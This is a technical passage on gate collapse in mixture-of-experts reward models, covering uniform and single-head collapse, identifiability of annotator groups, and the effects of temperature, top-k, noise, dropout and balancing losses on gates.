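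Adam and its variant AdamW, which Wang and colleagues used for ArmoRM's gate, can help a neglected head keep learning because they divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. This cancels a steady factor of g_k, so a head with a constant weight of 0.01 can in principle learn almost as fast as the leading head, and its logit need not stall. But the same rescaling also speeds up a falling logit. *PrefMoE* used AdamW, and its model still collapsed onto one expert within 1,000 epochs when trained without a balancing loss.

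## Why a gate stays uniform

A softmax gate usually starts with nearly equal weights. Its last layer is initialized with small random numbers, so the logits are all near zero and each of the K heads gets a weight of about 1/K. Uniform collapse therefore often means that the gate never moved far from its initial weights. The heads may agree too closely to move the gate, or the data may contain no disagreement that depends on the prompt. Such disagreement may also be impossible to detect from the labels, or the loss may directly reward equal weights.

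### Heads that learn the same thing

Under the pooled-score loss, the gradient on head k's logit is proportional to the difference between its margin D_k and the weighted average margin m. For three equally weighted heads with margins of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, the largest logit gradient is 0.009 when b = 1. With margins of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, it is 0.19, about 20 times as large.

The gate stalls in the same way under the mixture loss. If all heads give the annotator's choice the same probability, each head's share of the credit, h_k, equals its weight, g_k, and the gradient g_k − h_k is zero. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* trains its gate in a separate step to match these shares of credit, but when the heads agree, the target equals the current weights. In all of these cases, agreement leaves the gate where it was, usually near its initial weights, rather than moving it towards equal weights.

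Training can also keep the heads similar. If the heads are linear functions of the same frozen features and the gate weights them equally, the pooled-score loss gives every head the same update. The differences between heads then stay at their initial size while the part they share grows, so their margins become more correlated.

With the mixture loss, the gap between two heads' margins narrows when the heads are right and widens when they are wrong. Two equally weighted heads with margins of 1.2 and 0.8 get learning signals of 0.122 and 0.147, so the gap narrows. If the annotator chooses the other response, the margins are −1.2 and −0.8, the signals are 0.329 and 0.395, and the gap widens by more than it narrowed in the first case. A well-calibrated model is right about 73% of the time at margins near 1, and at that rate the two effects cancel, so the mixture loss also leaves the heads'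 differences roughly as they began.

### When one reward fits every prompt

A gate can stay uniform on a whole dataset, even though the previous section showed that equal weights could not last on a single comparison. There, a small lead in weight and a small lead in margin each increased the other. On a whole dataset, the same equations contain averages, which can be zero.

Write d for the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, f for the prompt features that the gate uses, and u for the error signal σ(−m). For two linear heads and a linear gate near equal weights, the leads grow at the rate (√c / 2) · s under the pooled-score loss. Here c is again the heads' learning rate divided by the gate's, and s is the largest singular value (roughly, the size) of the matrix

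M = average of u · f · dᵀ.

M is large when the model's remaining errors need different corrections on different kinds of prompt. Once the heads' average is the best single linear reward for the dataset, the average of u · d is zero, because otherwise a small change to the heads would reduce the loss. A head can then have an advantage on some prompts only if it has a disadvantage on others, which requires errors that vary with the prompt.

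For example, suppose half the prompts are about code and half are chat, and the only feature is length. If annotators choose the shorter answer 80% of the time for code and the longer one 80% of the time for chat, the best single weight on length is zero. With f = −1 for code and +1 for chat, and answers that differ in length by one unit, M is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3, so the gate starts to separate the two kinds of prompt. If annotators instead choose the shorter answer 80% of the time for both, the best single reward gives the shorter answer a margin of log 4. Annotators still go against the majority in a fifth of comparisons, but the gate can learn nothing from this because the errors cancel within each kind of prompt, making M zero.

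Xu and colleagues' condition for a linear gate under the square loss has the same form. The Adam optimiser doesn't remove this requirement. It can amplify a small, steady gradient, but here the gradient changes sign from one comparison to the next and averages to zero. No prompt-based gate would predict the labels better than equal weights in this case, so they are not a fault.

### What pairwise labels leave open

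Even when annotators belong to distinct groups, their labels may not reveal it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses what can be inferred from anonymous choices between two responses. A 50-50 split has at least three explanations. Every annotator may be wavering, half may always choose A and half always B, or all may consider the responses tied and pick at random because the form demands an answer. Separate heads are useful only in the second case, but anonymous labels fit all three equally well.

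Asking the same annotator twice would identify the camps. Two different annotators disagree half the time under every explanation, but a member of a fixed camp never contradicts their own earlier answer. Letting annotators answer "tie" would separate ties from wavering. Saravanan and colleagues tested these remedies only on synthetic data built to match their theory, but real data can contain both kinds of disagreement. *PrefMoE* describes crowdsourced robot comparisons in which annotators contradict both one another and their own earlier labels.

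Pooling many comparisons in a reward model does not, in general, make up for having only one label on each. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves this using a model in which each annotator has a preference vector β and scores a response by β · φ, where φ is a known list of the response's features. The distribution of β across the population can't be recovered from one binary choice per annotator, even with infinitely many annotators. For example, if half have the vector β and half have −β, every comparison splits 50-50, whatever β is.

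The same algebra applies to less symmetrical populations. If 60% of annotators have β and 40% have −β, every comparison has the same outcome probabilities as it would if 20% had β and 80% were indifferent. A mixture with two opposed heads and a mixture with one useful head and one flat head would fit these labels equally well.

Chidambaram and colleagues then use a 2012 econometrics theorem to show that one choice from three responses is enough. Suppose half the annotators score a short, a medium and a long answer at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half reverse the scores. Both groups choose the medium answer 12% of the time, while indifferent annotators would choose it 33% of the time. The theorem requires rewards that are linear in known features, features that vary in every direction around zero, and a distribution of β without extremely heavy tails. It also requires β to be independent of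 the prompts and responses each annotator gets.

The theorem assumes that an annotator's group is independent of the prompt. Under that assumption, the correct weights for a prompt-based gate are the same on every prompt, and they are equal if the groups are the same size. Choices among three options could reveal that the groups exist, but a gate would need information about the annotator to route between them.

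In a simulation, Chidambaram and colleagues trained a mixture of policies, not reward heads, on one choice from each simulated user. Two of the three user types had exactly opposite preferences. Accuracy for these two types was 51.5% and 55.0% when users chose between two options, and 58.4% for both when users chose among three. Models trained with the true types known reached 76.0% and 77.3%. Identifiability may not explain the whole gain from the third option, since a choice among three also carries more information than a choice between two.

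Many binary labels from each annotator can also work. Recovering one person's β from their labels alone requires comparisons that cover every direction in feature space, and a linear head on a language model has thousands of parameters. Grouping similar annotators reduces the number of comparisons needed from each person. With 32 binary answers from each simulated survey respondent, the mixture achieved larger reward margins than a single policy for all four countries tested, although accuracy was about the same.

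Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, reach a more favourable result for a narrower case. With exactly two groups and at least five items, the pairwise choice probabilities determine each group's scores and size, except in a set of special cases with zero volume, which includes exact opposites. The two results are compatible because Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of preferences. Zhang and colleagues also assume exact probabilities for every pair from a fixed set of items. A preference dataset often has only one label per pair, so cases close to the exceptions would be hard to resolve in practice.

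Identifying more groups requires more items. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) summarises a result for rankings of whole lists, which give more information than pairwise comparisons. A mixture of H groups is not identifiable from rankings of n items if H is at least (n + 1)/2, so identifying ten groups requires at least 20 items. None of these identifiability results comes from a gated reward model, so unidentifiable groups are a possible but undemonstrated cause of uniform weights.

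### MiCRo's theorem and regulariser

MiCRo assumes that the mix of annotator groups does depend on the prompt. Shen and colleagues motivate it with a lower bound on the loss of any single reward function. If every group has a share of at least ρ on every prompt, then

loss ≥ 2ρK · (average over prompts of Var(p_1, …, p_K)) + H.

Here p_k is the probability that group k prefers the first of two responses, averaged over the pairs the policy produces for a prompt. H is the loss that would remain if the model had the correct probabilities and knew which group each annotator belonged to. The first term grows as the groups differ more, and no single reward can remove it.

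A mixture can't remove it either. The proof assumes only that the model predicts one probability per comparison without knowing the annotator's group, which is also true of a mixture. Suppose two equally sized groups prefer a response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The best single reward predicts 0.5, and its loss is 0.37 above H. A mixture with perfect heads and a perfect gate also predicts 0.5, so it has the same loss.

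A mixture can fit preference patterns across three or more responses that a single reward cannot. Suppose half the annotators score A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the rest are indifferent. A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A single reward that matches both rates must predict that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true rate is 74%. The mixture matches all three rates, even with equal weights on every prompt.

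Averaging over pairs also weakens the theorem. If both responses come independently from the same policy, as Shen and colleagues assume, each group prefers the first one half the time on average, so the variance is zero. Applying their argument to each pair separately avoids this. The assumption about ρ is also awkward, because sharp routing makes sense when some groups are almost absent on some prompts. In that case ρ is close to zero, the first term nearly vanishes, and the bound is little more than H.

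To stop one head from dominating, Shen and colleagues add 0.5 times the average of g_1 log g_1 + … + g_K log g_K over prompts to the mixture loss. This average is the negative of the mean per-prompt entropy, so it is lowest when all weights are equal on every prompt. The regulariser therefore penalises a gate that sends coding prompts to one head and dangerous requests to another, even if the gate uses all the heads equally overall. Preventing domination would require only that the weights averaged over the batch have high entropy.

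How far it flattens the weights depends on how much the heads disagree. For a set of comparisons that share the same gate weights, the best weights satisfy

g_k ∝ exp(2 · average of p_k / P),

where p_k is now head k's probability for the annotator's choice and P is the mixture's. If one head always gives 0.7 and another 0.6, the weights are 0.58 and 0.42, with a scaled entropy of 0.98. Without the regulariser, the gate would keep moving towards the better head. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The regulariser therefore allows sharp routing only when the heads differ strongly and consistently.

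Shen and colleagues encouraged such differences by training on labels for separate attributes, such as clarity and creativity, and removing pairs on which all attributes agreed. On RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal), a dataset in which the preferred response changes with the attribute, one of the ten heads was right on 100% of clarity comparisons and 28% of linguistic-creativity ones, while another scored 28% and 95%. The gate also gave example prompts visibly different weights. On HelpSteer2, three of the five heads were within three percentage points of one another on every attribute, while the other two did better on verbosity and complexity. Heads can therefore differ under the same regulariser when the labels conflict enough.

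### Three objectives on the same data

The most direct evidence on uniform collapse in reward models comes from Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. They trained linear heads and a small gate on a frozen 3B reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, varying only the objective. The plain mixture used the mixture loss alone, and MiCRo added its entropy term. The regularised version lowered per-prompt entropy, raised batch entropy and penalised correlation between the heads' margins.

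Their first dataset was Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a set of comparisons from Reddit. They used 36,000 of these for training and sorted the subreddits into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction), which they never gave to the models as labels. Each mixture had five heads. After training, they assigned each head the most common category among the 50 validation prompts where it received the most weight. Purity is the share of the head's top 50 test prompts, again by weight, that belong to that category. Specialisation is the head's accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all five heads on it. The results are averages over three runs.

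| | Single head | Plain mixture | MiCRo | Regularised mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt entropy | – | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Correlation between heads' margins | – | 0.594 | 0.525 | 0.010 |
| Expert purity (%) | – | 60.80 | 50.27 | 84.76 |
| Specialisation (points) | – | −0.43 | 0.24 | 5.56 |
| Accuracy (%) | 70.71 | 72.88 | 72.64 | 70.18 |

With five heads, an entropy of 0.996 means a typical weight is within about 0.02 of 0.20. Purity can still reach 60.80% because it depends only on which prompts give a head the most weight, however small the difference. Purity also has a high floor because 41% of the test comparisons are academic.

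MiCRo's regulariser can't be the main cause of the uniform weights here, because the plain mixture was nearly uniform without it. To prevent collapse, Wang, Mu and colleagues applied dropout and random noise to the gate in every mixture, including the plain one, and this may have helped keep the weights even.

The heads of the plain mixture differed from one another, with a correlation of 0.594, but none did better on the prompts that favoured it. One would expect this if most of their differences were left over from random initialisation.

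The regularised mixture recovered all four categories, so the gate's input contained enough information to separate them. It is less clear whether people's preferences differ between the categories in a way that calls for separate heads. The added terms force the gate to divide the prompts sharply and evenly, and dividing them by topic is an easy way to do that, but it didn't improve predictions. Specialisation is also measured relative to the other heads, so it rises when they get worse. In one run, the cooking head was right on 68% of cooking comparisons, against an average of 60% for the five heads, but one of the others was right on only 50%. One reward may therefore fit nearly every prompt in SHP.

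The second dataset, preference-700K, combines several public preference datasets and so covers a wider range of tasks. Wang, Mu and colleagues trained 20 heads on a sample of 36,000 comparisons. Because no true categories were available, they measured specialisation using, for each head, the 10% of test prompts on which its weight was highest. The plain mixture scored 0.09 for specialisation, MiCRo 0.04 and the regularised mixture 15.13. Their accuracies were 84.82%, 84.68% and 83.78% respectively, compared with 83.52% for a single head.

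A language model also described each head's top prompts, and the description was used to predict the head's weight on other prompts. The correlation was 0.29 for the plain mixture, 0.15 for MiCRo and 0.38 for the regularised version. The entropy of the weights on this dataset isn't reported. The plain mixture and MiCRo had near-zero specialisation scores, so their gates didn't favour better heads, but their weights may have been less even than on SHP.

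### Whether averaging does harm

Equal weights are arguably harmless averaging. The plain mixture was more accurate than the regularised one by 2.7 points on SHP and 1.0 on preference-700K, and it beat a single head on both. Its lead over the single head can't come from adapting the weights to the prompt, because an equal average of linear heads is itself a single linear head. The lead may come from training with the mixture loss or from chance. In a separate single run on SHP, the plain mixture scored only 70.67%. With an 8B backbone on preference-700K, the regularised and plain mixtures were level, at 82.64% and 82.56%.

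The gate in Hussamuddin and Fayyaz's emotion classifier had collapsed onto a few experts, so their study is evidence about diversity in general, not about uniform weights. Restoring diversity did not clearly improve accuracy there either (the 95% interval for the change was −4.7 to +7.3 points). They suggest that with only 3,838 training examples, using more experts left each with too little to learn from. A linear reward head has far fewer parameters to fit, so this explanation may apply less to reward models.

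The harm from averaging is clearer when the desired preferences change. Wang, Mu and colleagues took the mixtures trained on preference-700K, froze the heads and retrained only the gate with 50 examples of a new preference, such as humour or scientific rigour. Average accuracy over seven such preferences rose from 43.9% to 53.5% for the plain mixture and from 46.3% to 72.1% for the regularised one. Both used the same gate design and adaptation procedure, so the difference comes from the plain mixture's redundant heads, which limit what a gate can gain by reweighting them.

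The size of this advantage depends on the training data. Trained on LMArena, a dataset of votes on chatbot answers, the plain mixture reached 78.7% after adaptation and the regularised one 79.2%. An ensemble of 20 reward models with one set of weights for all prompts scored slightly higher, at 80.0%.

Equal weights don't guarantee a fair average of people's preferences either. Suppose half the annotators prefer A by 4 points and half prefer B by 1. The average margin is 1.5 in favour of A, but A wins only 63% of comparisons, the same as if everyone preferred it by 0.51. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that anonymous preferences cannot reveal the average reward across different types of user. A single averaged reward fitted to these labels can therefore be well calibrated and still understate how much one group would lose.

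## What temperature, noise and hard selection do to the gate

A designer can make a gate sharper or flatter without changing the heads or the data, usually by dividing the logits by a temperature, keeping only the highest-scoring heads, or adding random noise to the gate during training. All three methods also change how fast the gate learns, which affects whether it moves away from its initial uniform weights and whether it can correct an early mistake.

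### Temperature and the weights

With temperature T, the gate gives head k the weight g_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where z_k is the head's logit and the sum runs over all heads. The table shows the weights for logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| T | Weights | Scaled entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.997 |

Changing the temperature never changes the order of the heads. *Mixture of Channel Experts* (2026), which uses softmax weights to mix channels inside a neural network, describes the possible weights as a one-dimensional curve that runs from all the weight on the top-scoring head to equal weight on every head. Temperature can therefore make a gate look collapsed or uniform, but it can't correct a gate that scores the wrong head highest.

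Changing the gate's temperature T can still change which response wins. If the heads in the table have margins of −1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, the total margin is −0.36 at T = 1 and +0.40 at T = 10. The Bradley-Terry scale (ArmoRM's β) can't change the winner, because it multiplies the total margin after the gate has combined the heads.

### Temperature and the speed of learning

Under the pooled-score loss, the gradient on head k's logit becomes

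∂L/∂z_k = −(b/T) · σ(−b·m) · g_k · (D_k − m).

The temperature divides both the gradient and the logits when the softmax turns them into weights. With plain gradient descent, the weights therefore change in proportion to 1/T².

The next table shows this calculation for two frozen heads, with the product of the error signal and the difference in margins held at 1. The second column gives the time it takes the better head's weight to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. In the last two columns, the worse head starts ahead by one logit. They give that head's initial weight and the time it takes the two weights to become equal.

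| T | Time to leave uniform | Initial weight of the worse head | Time to undo its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 664 | 0.52 | 20 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.993 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.99995 | 110 |

A gate at T = 10 takes 100 times as long to move away from uniform weights as one at T = 1, so a short training run could end with nearly equal weights even though the heads differ usefully. At T = 0.1 the gate settles on a head almost at once, but undoing a wrong choice takes 50 times as long as at T = 1. Whether an early lead freezes the choice depends on its size relative to T. Random initial logits are usually much smaller than 1, so initialisation alone would freeze the choice only at temperatures below 0.1.

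Adam's rescaling of gradients cancels one of the two factors of T, so a gate trained with Adam at T = 10 would move away from uniform weights roughly 10 times more slowly than at T = 1, not 100 times.

If the heads train along with the gate, a lead in weight and a lead in margin reinforce each other. A higher temperature weakens this loop by reducing the growth rate derived earlier from (u/2)·√c to (u/2)·√c/T. With the same starting values as before (an error signal of 0.5, equal learning rates and decay rates of 0.01), equal weights are unstable at any temperature below 25, so a temperature of 10 would delay collapse but not prevent it.

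In the toy model that Kiselev analyses, a lower temperature makes an established lead harder to reverse. With a reinforcement strength of 4, as in the earlier example, halving T from 1 to 0.5 roughly doubles the outside bias needed to reverse the lead, from 1.07 to 2.15. At T = 2 or above, no lead can lock in.

### ArmoRM's temperature of 10

A fixed temperature restricts a gate less than the first table suggests. If training multiplies the last layer's weights and biases by T, the division by T cancels and the gate computes what it would have computed at T = 1. *Mixture of Channel Experts* similarly notes that a learned temperature adds nothing that learned logits can't already express if it doesn't depend on the input. The temperature still affects where the gate starts and how fast it learns. If training uses weight decay, a higher temperature also makes sharp gate weights harder to learn,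 because they require larger parameters, which weight decay shrinks more.

Wang and colleagues describe ArmoRM's gate as an ordinary softmax, but the configuration file published by RLHFlow, the group that released the model, sets a gate temperature of 10. The released code divides the logits by this temperature, which is separate from the scale β, before applying the softmax.

The gate moved away from uniform weights. In the model's documentation, Wang and colleagues print the three coefficients largest in magnitude for a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful". They are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for HelpSteer's verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following, whereas equal weights would each be 0.053. The negative value comes from the correction for length, since a softmax can't produce one.

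The ratio of 0.199 to 0.079 implies a gap of about 9.3 between the two logits. At T = 1, the same gap would have given a ratio of about 11,000. The logits have grown large enough to overcome much of the temperature's flattening, though the weights are still fairly spread out. One prompt can't show whether the weights change from prompt to prompt. Oddly, code complexity gets the most weight for a question about synonyms, which suggests that a head's name may be a poor guide to how the gate uses it.

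### Learned and measured temperatures

A temperature that depends on the input lets the gate be sharp on some inputs and flat on others, but it also gives training another way to collapse the gate. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses a small network to predict the temperature T for routing in a language model. Training could reduce the task loss by making T very low for every input, which would make the routing deterministic. The method discourages this by adding the negative average of log T to the loss. This term keeps falling as T rises, so too large a coefficient would push the router towards uniform weights instead.

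Learning a temperature together with the gate's other parameters can make them all much harder to estimate. *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function* (Pham, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers whose gate uses sigmoids instead of a softmax. Without a temperature, and with the right number of experts, the estimated parameters approach the true ones at a rate of roughly 1/√n for n examples. With a temperature, they converge more slowly than any power of 1/n, because the gate's score, (α·x + β)/τ, doesn't change if α, β and τ all double. A score based on distance restores the faster rate. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues proved a similar slowdown for softmax gates with a temperature. These results concern recovering the true parameters, and a gate can predict well even if its temperature remains undetermined. In that case, the learned temperature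 isn't very informative.

Router temperature can have small measured effects in language models. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) varied it, along with the number of experts active on each token, in a model with 1,024 experts. Lowering the paper's τ spreads the weight more widely, which is the opposite of lowering T. The results are in perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

| Active experts | τ | Best perplexity |
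|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 33.93 |
| 12 | 15 | 34.06 |
| 24 | 30 | 34.12 |
| 24 | 15 | 33.85 |
| 24 | learned (11 to 15) | 34.16 |
| 48 | 30 | 33.92 |
| 48 | 10 | 33.98 |

All ten configurations in the experiment fell within 0.82 of one another. Each ran with a single random seed, and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.25, so the differences in the table could be noise. Reward heads may be more sensitive to the choice of configuration, because they have no later layers to compensate for a bad mixture.

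### The Hedge update

A temperature can also set the targets on which a gate trains. After training MiCRo's mixture, Shen and colleagues freeze the heads and refit the gate to particular preferences, using 50 labelled comparisons per attribute. For each comparison they compute target weights with the Hedge algorithm, a standard method for combining several predictors:

new g_k ∝ old g_k · exp(−L_k/τ), where L_k = −log p_k.

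L_k is head k's own loss on that comparison. The new weights minimise the weighted average of the heads' losses plus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old weights, so the old weights have little influence when τ is small. At τ = 1, exp(−L_k) equals p_k, and the new weights are the credit shares h_k from the mixture loss.

Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 on HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 on RPR, which amounts to raising each p_k to the power of 1,000 and 10,000 respectively. If two heads start with equal weights and their losses differ by 0.01, then at τ = 0.001 the better head's weight is multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000, relative to the other's, and it gets 99.995% of the total. Margins of 1.04 and 1.00 are far enough apart to produce that difference in loss. The old weights would have to favour the other head by about 22,000 to 1 to cancel the effect.

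The gate itself doesn't become this sharp. It trains for 10 epochs to match the targets under a cross-entropy loss, with the targets recomputed at the start of each epoch. Its input contains the prompt and a description of the preference, but not the responses, so it can't determine which head will have the lowest loss on a given pair. For comparisons that it can't distinguish, cross-entropy is lowest when the gate outputs the average of their targets. If one head has the lowest loss on 70% of them and another on 30%, the gate learns weights of about 0.7 and 0.3.

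These weights reflect only how often each head has the lowest loss, not the size of its lead. Suppose head A has a loss of 0.05 on half the comparisons and 3.0 on the rest, head B has the reverse, and head C always has a loss of 0.10. A and B each win half the time, so the averaged targets give them 0.5 each and C zero. The resulting mixture assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 0.50, for a loss of 0.69, although C alone would have achieved 0.10. Minimising the same objective with one set of weights for all the comparisons would have chosen C, as would repeated updates at τ = 1.

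Wrong labels cause a related problem because the head whose prediction is most wrong has the lowest loss on a mislabelled comparison, and at a low τ it gets the whole target. Averaging limits the damage because if 5% of labels are wrong, they can shift only about 5% of the weight. The refitted gates predicted preferences better on average than fixed mixture weights did, so the heads that often had the lowest loss in these datasets were probably good.

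### Top-k selection

Changing the temperature still leaves every head with some weight, however small. Top-k selection keeps the k highest logits and sets the other weights to zero. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 and k = 2, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The excluded head and its logit also receive no gradient from that comparison. A neglected head can recover slowly under a softmax gate, but under top-k its recovery depends on the selected heads' logits falling or on updates from other prompts.

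If the gate keeps only one head, that head's weight is always 1 and the loss no longer depends on the gate's logits. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) tries to avoid this by applying the softmax to all experts before selecting any, so that all of them receive gradients even at k = 1. But the method then divides the selected probabilities by their sum, which cancels the unselected logits. At k = 1 the weight is p/p = 1, so by the paper's own formula only the balancing loss can train the router. Omitting the division would let gradients from the main loss through, but in a reward model the weights would no longer sum to 1, and rewards would shrink on prompts where the gate spread its probability across several heads.

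Kiselev gets around the missing gradient with a straight-through estimator, which uses the hard choice to make the prediction and the softmax's gradient to train the router. The task was to fit a function with two different halves using two linear experts, while an outside bias pushed the router towards one of them. A router that blended the experts kept using both until the bias became large. With hard selection and no balancing loss, nearly all inputs quickly went to one expert, and the error rose. The routers also differed in other details, so the comparison only suggests that hard selection itself was the cause.

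Average weights can also look balanced when hard selection has collapsed the routing. If a gate's weights are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 on every prompt, both entropies are 1.00, but selecting the top head sends every prompt to the same head. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) therefore treats balance in the soft weights and in the actual assignments as separate goals. A developer who adds top-k to a gate needs to compute batch entropy both before and after the selection.

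One reward model, *UMM-RM*, does use hard selection, but in its expert layers rather than over its heads. In each of these layers, one shared expert has a fixed weight α on every token, regardless of the router, and the top m of the other experts divide the remaining 1 − α. All the experts start as copies of the same layer, so at first the loss is the same whichever ones the router selects. Selection can break this tie because each token updates only the chosen experts.

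### Weights of exactly zero without top-k

Another function, α-entmax, produces exact zeros without fixing the number of heads in advance. Its weights are

g_k = max(0, (α − 1)·z_k − t)^(1/(α − 1)),

where t is the number that makes them sum to 1. As α approaches 1 the function becomes a softmax. At α = 1.2, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05, which is a little sharper than a softmax. With two heads, a gap of 5 logits gives weights of exactly 1 and 0, where a softmax would give 0.993 and 0.007.

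*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) uses entmax with α = 1.2 to mix adapters, small add-on modules that are each trained to steer a language model towards one objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The weights therefore combine parts of a policy, not reward scores. Entmax lets the gate reproduce a single adapter exactly, which softmax can only approach. Kong and colleagues train the gates by evolution, so it doesn't matter that an adapter with zero weight would get no gradient. They randomly combine and alter the gates' parameters and keep the candidates that offer the best trade-offs between objectives.

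Their evolved gates did much better than gates trained by gradient descent. However, they took the gradient-trained results from a different system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Their ablations also don't compare entmax with a softmax. In a reward gate trained by gradient descent, exact zeros would bring back the top-k problem, because a safety head with zero weight on some kind of prompt would have no direct way to regain weight there.

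The slow recovery comes from the softmax, not from requiring the weights to sum to 1. Xu and colleagues show that if training changes the weights directly and projects them back onto the set of valid weights, a suppressed expert recovers in bounded time, however small its starting share. This is easy when the model uses the same weights for every prompt, but when a gate computes them from the prompt, training can only change them by updating the gate's parameters.

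### Noise and dropout

Random noise gives heads a chance to be selected when the gate would otherwise ignore them. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/N to the scores of N experts. When the experts are nearly tied, with weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, this reduces the first expert's share of top selections from 100% to about 36%. Noise of this size has little effect once one expert has a clear lead. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top expert is still selected about 98% of the time.

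The noise can also depend on the input. *Mixture of Length and Pruning Experts for Knowledge Graphs Reasoning* (2025) follows a 2017 design by Shazeer and colleagues in which the router learns how much noise to add. If the noise raises the loss, training can shrink it towards zero, and exploration then stops. The formula adds the noise, selects the top k experts, and then divides their scores by a temperature, so the temperature affects how the selected experts share the weight but not which experts the router selects. Input jitter is a simpler variant that multiplies the gate's input by random factors close to 1.

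A reward model has to apply the same noise to both responses in a comparison. Suppose two responses each score 0.9 on one head and 0.3 on another. If noise makes the weights 0.5 and 0.5 for one response and 0.6 and 0.4 for the other, the totals are 0.60 and 0.66. This false margin of 0.06 is as large as a typical real margin in ArmoRM. Noise also has to be off when the model scores the policy's responses, or the same response would get a different reward each time.

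Gate dropout sets each head's weight to zero with some probability and rescales the rest. It mainly benefits heads that train with the gate. If three heads have weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, dropping each with a probability of 10% raises the average weight of each low-weight head during training from 0.01 to about 0.06. When the leading head is dropped, the error signal depends only on the others, so they can learn from comparisons that the leading head already gets right. The heads may become more redundant, because each has to learn to stand in for the others.

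In 2019, Zhao and colleagues described an early use of gate dropout in a system for ranking YouTube videos. The system predicted several objectives, covering both engagement, such as clicks, and satisfaction, such as likes, and each objective had its own gate over a shared set of experts. In about 20% of training runs, gates became polarised, giving almost no weight to most experts, and predictions for the affected objectives got worse. Dropping experts with a probability of 10% and rescaling the remaining weights removed the problem. The failure resembles single-expert collapse, although these gates mixed internal features rather than scores.

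Dropout and noise are less effective against uniform collapse because they give the gate no information about which head suits which prompt. The plain mixture that Wang, Mu and colleagues trained on Reddit data used both, and its weights still ended up nearly equal.

### Annealing

Temperature annealing starts training at a high temperature and lowers it gradually. At first, chance differences between logits hardly affect the weights, so every head gets a similar share of the training signal. As the temperature falls, the gate can concentrate weight on particular heads. The schedule has to leave enough time at intermediate temperatures, because a gate at T = 10 learns slowly and one at T = 0.1 can hardly shift weight away from the heads that already have it.

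Lowering the temperature sharpens the weights even if the gate has learned nothing. Logits of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 could easily be left over from random initialisation, but at T = 0.01 they give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as logits of 2, 1 and 0 at T = 1. If these random logits vary from prompt to prompt, per-prompt entropy falls while batch entropy stays high, and the gate appears to have specialised. Shuffling the gate weights while keeping the same heads would test for this. If the gate had learned nothing, its accuracy would be no better than that of the shuffled version.

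## What balancing losses equalise, and what they miss

Temperature, noise and hard selection change how a gate spreads its weight, but they don't set a target for how much each head is used. A balancing loss sets one, usually equal use, and adds a penalty to the training objective for deviating from it. Nearly all research on balancing losses concerns sparse language models, and only part of it applies to reward heads.

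### The standard auxiliary loss

For N experts, the usual penalty is

L_aux = α · N · (f_1 P_1 + … + f_N P_N).

Here f_i is the share of a batch's expert selections that go to expert i, P_i is the average softmax weight of expert i before top-k selection, and α sets the strength of the penalty. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) traces this loss to Shazeer and colleagues (2017). The Switch Transformer later made it common.

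Suppose four experts receive 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the selections, and their average weights are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The products f_i P_i add up to 0.43, so the loss before multiplying by α is 4 × 0.43 = 1.72, compared with 1 under equal use.

The selection shares f_i are counts and have no gradient, so the loss acts only through the softmax weights. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, derive its gradient on expert k's logit for one token:

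(α/B) · s_k · (N f_k − (s_1 N f_1 + … + s_N N f_N)),

where s_k is the token's softmax weight for expert k and B is the number of tokens in the batch. For a token whose weights match the averages above, the gradient before the factor α/B is 0.55 × (2.8 − 1.72) = 0.594 for the busy expert and 0.15 × (0.4 − 1.72) = −0.198 for each of the others. Gradient descent therefore lowers the busy expert's logit and raises the rest. The factor s_k is the same one that slows a neglected expert's recovery under the task loss. An expert with a weight of 0.01 gets only about a fifteenth of the push that an equally underused expert gets at 0.15.

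The balancing loss also leaves some imbalance. Its correction depends on the current imbalance and vanishes when the experts are used equally. If the task loss keeps favouring one expert, training settles where the two gradients cancel, with that expert still used more than the others. Hou and Yurtsever show that this remaining imbalance shrinks in proportion to 1/α, where α is the weight on the balancing loss, but never reaches zero. Raising α to reduce it gives more influence to an objective unrelated to prediction.

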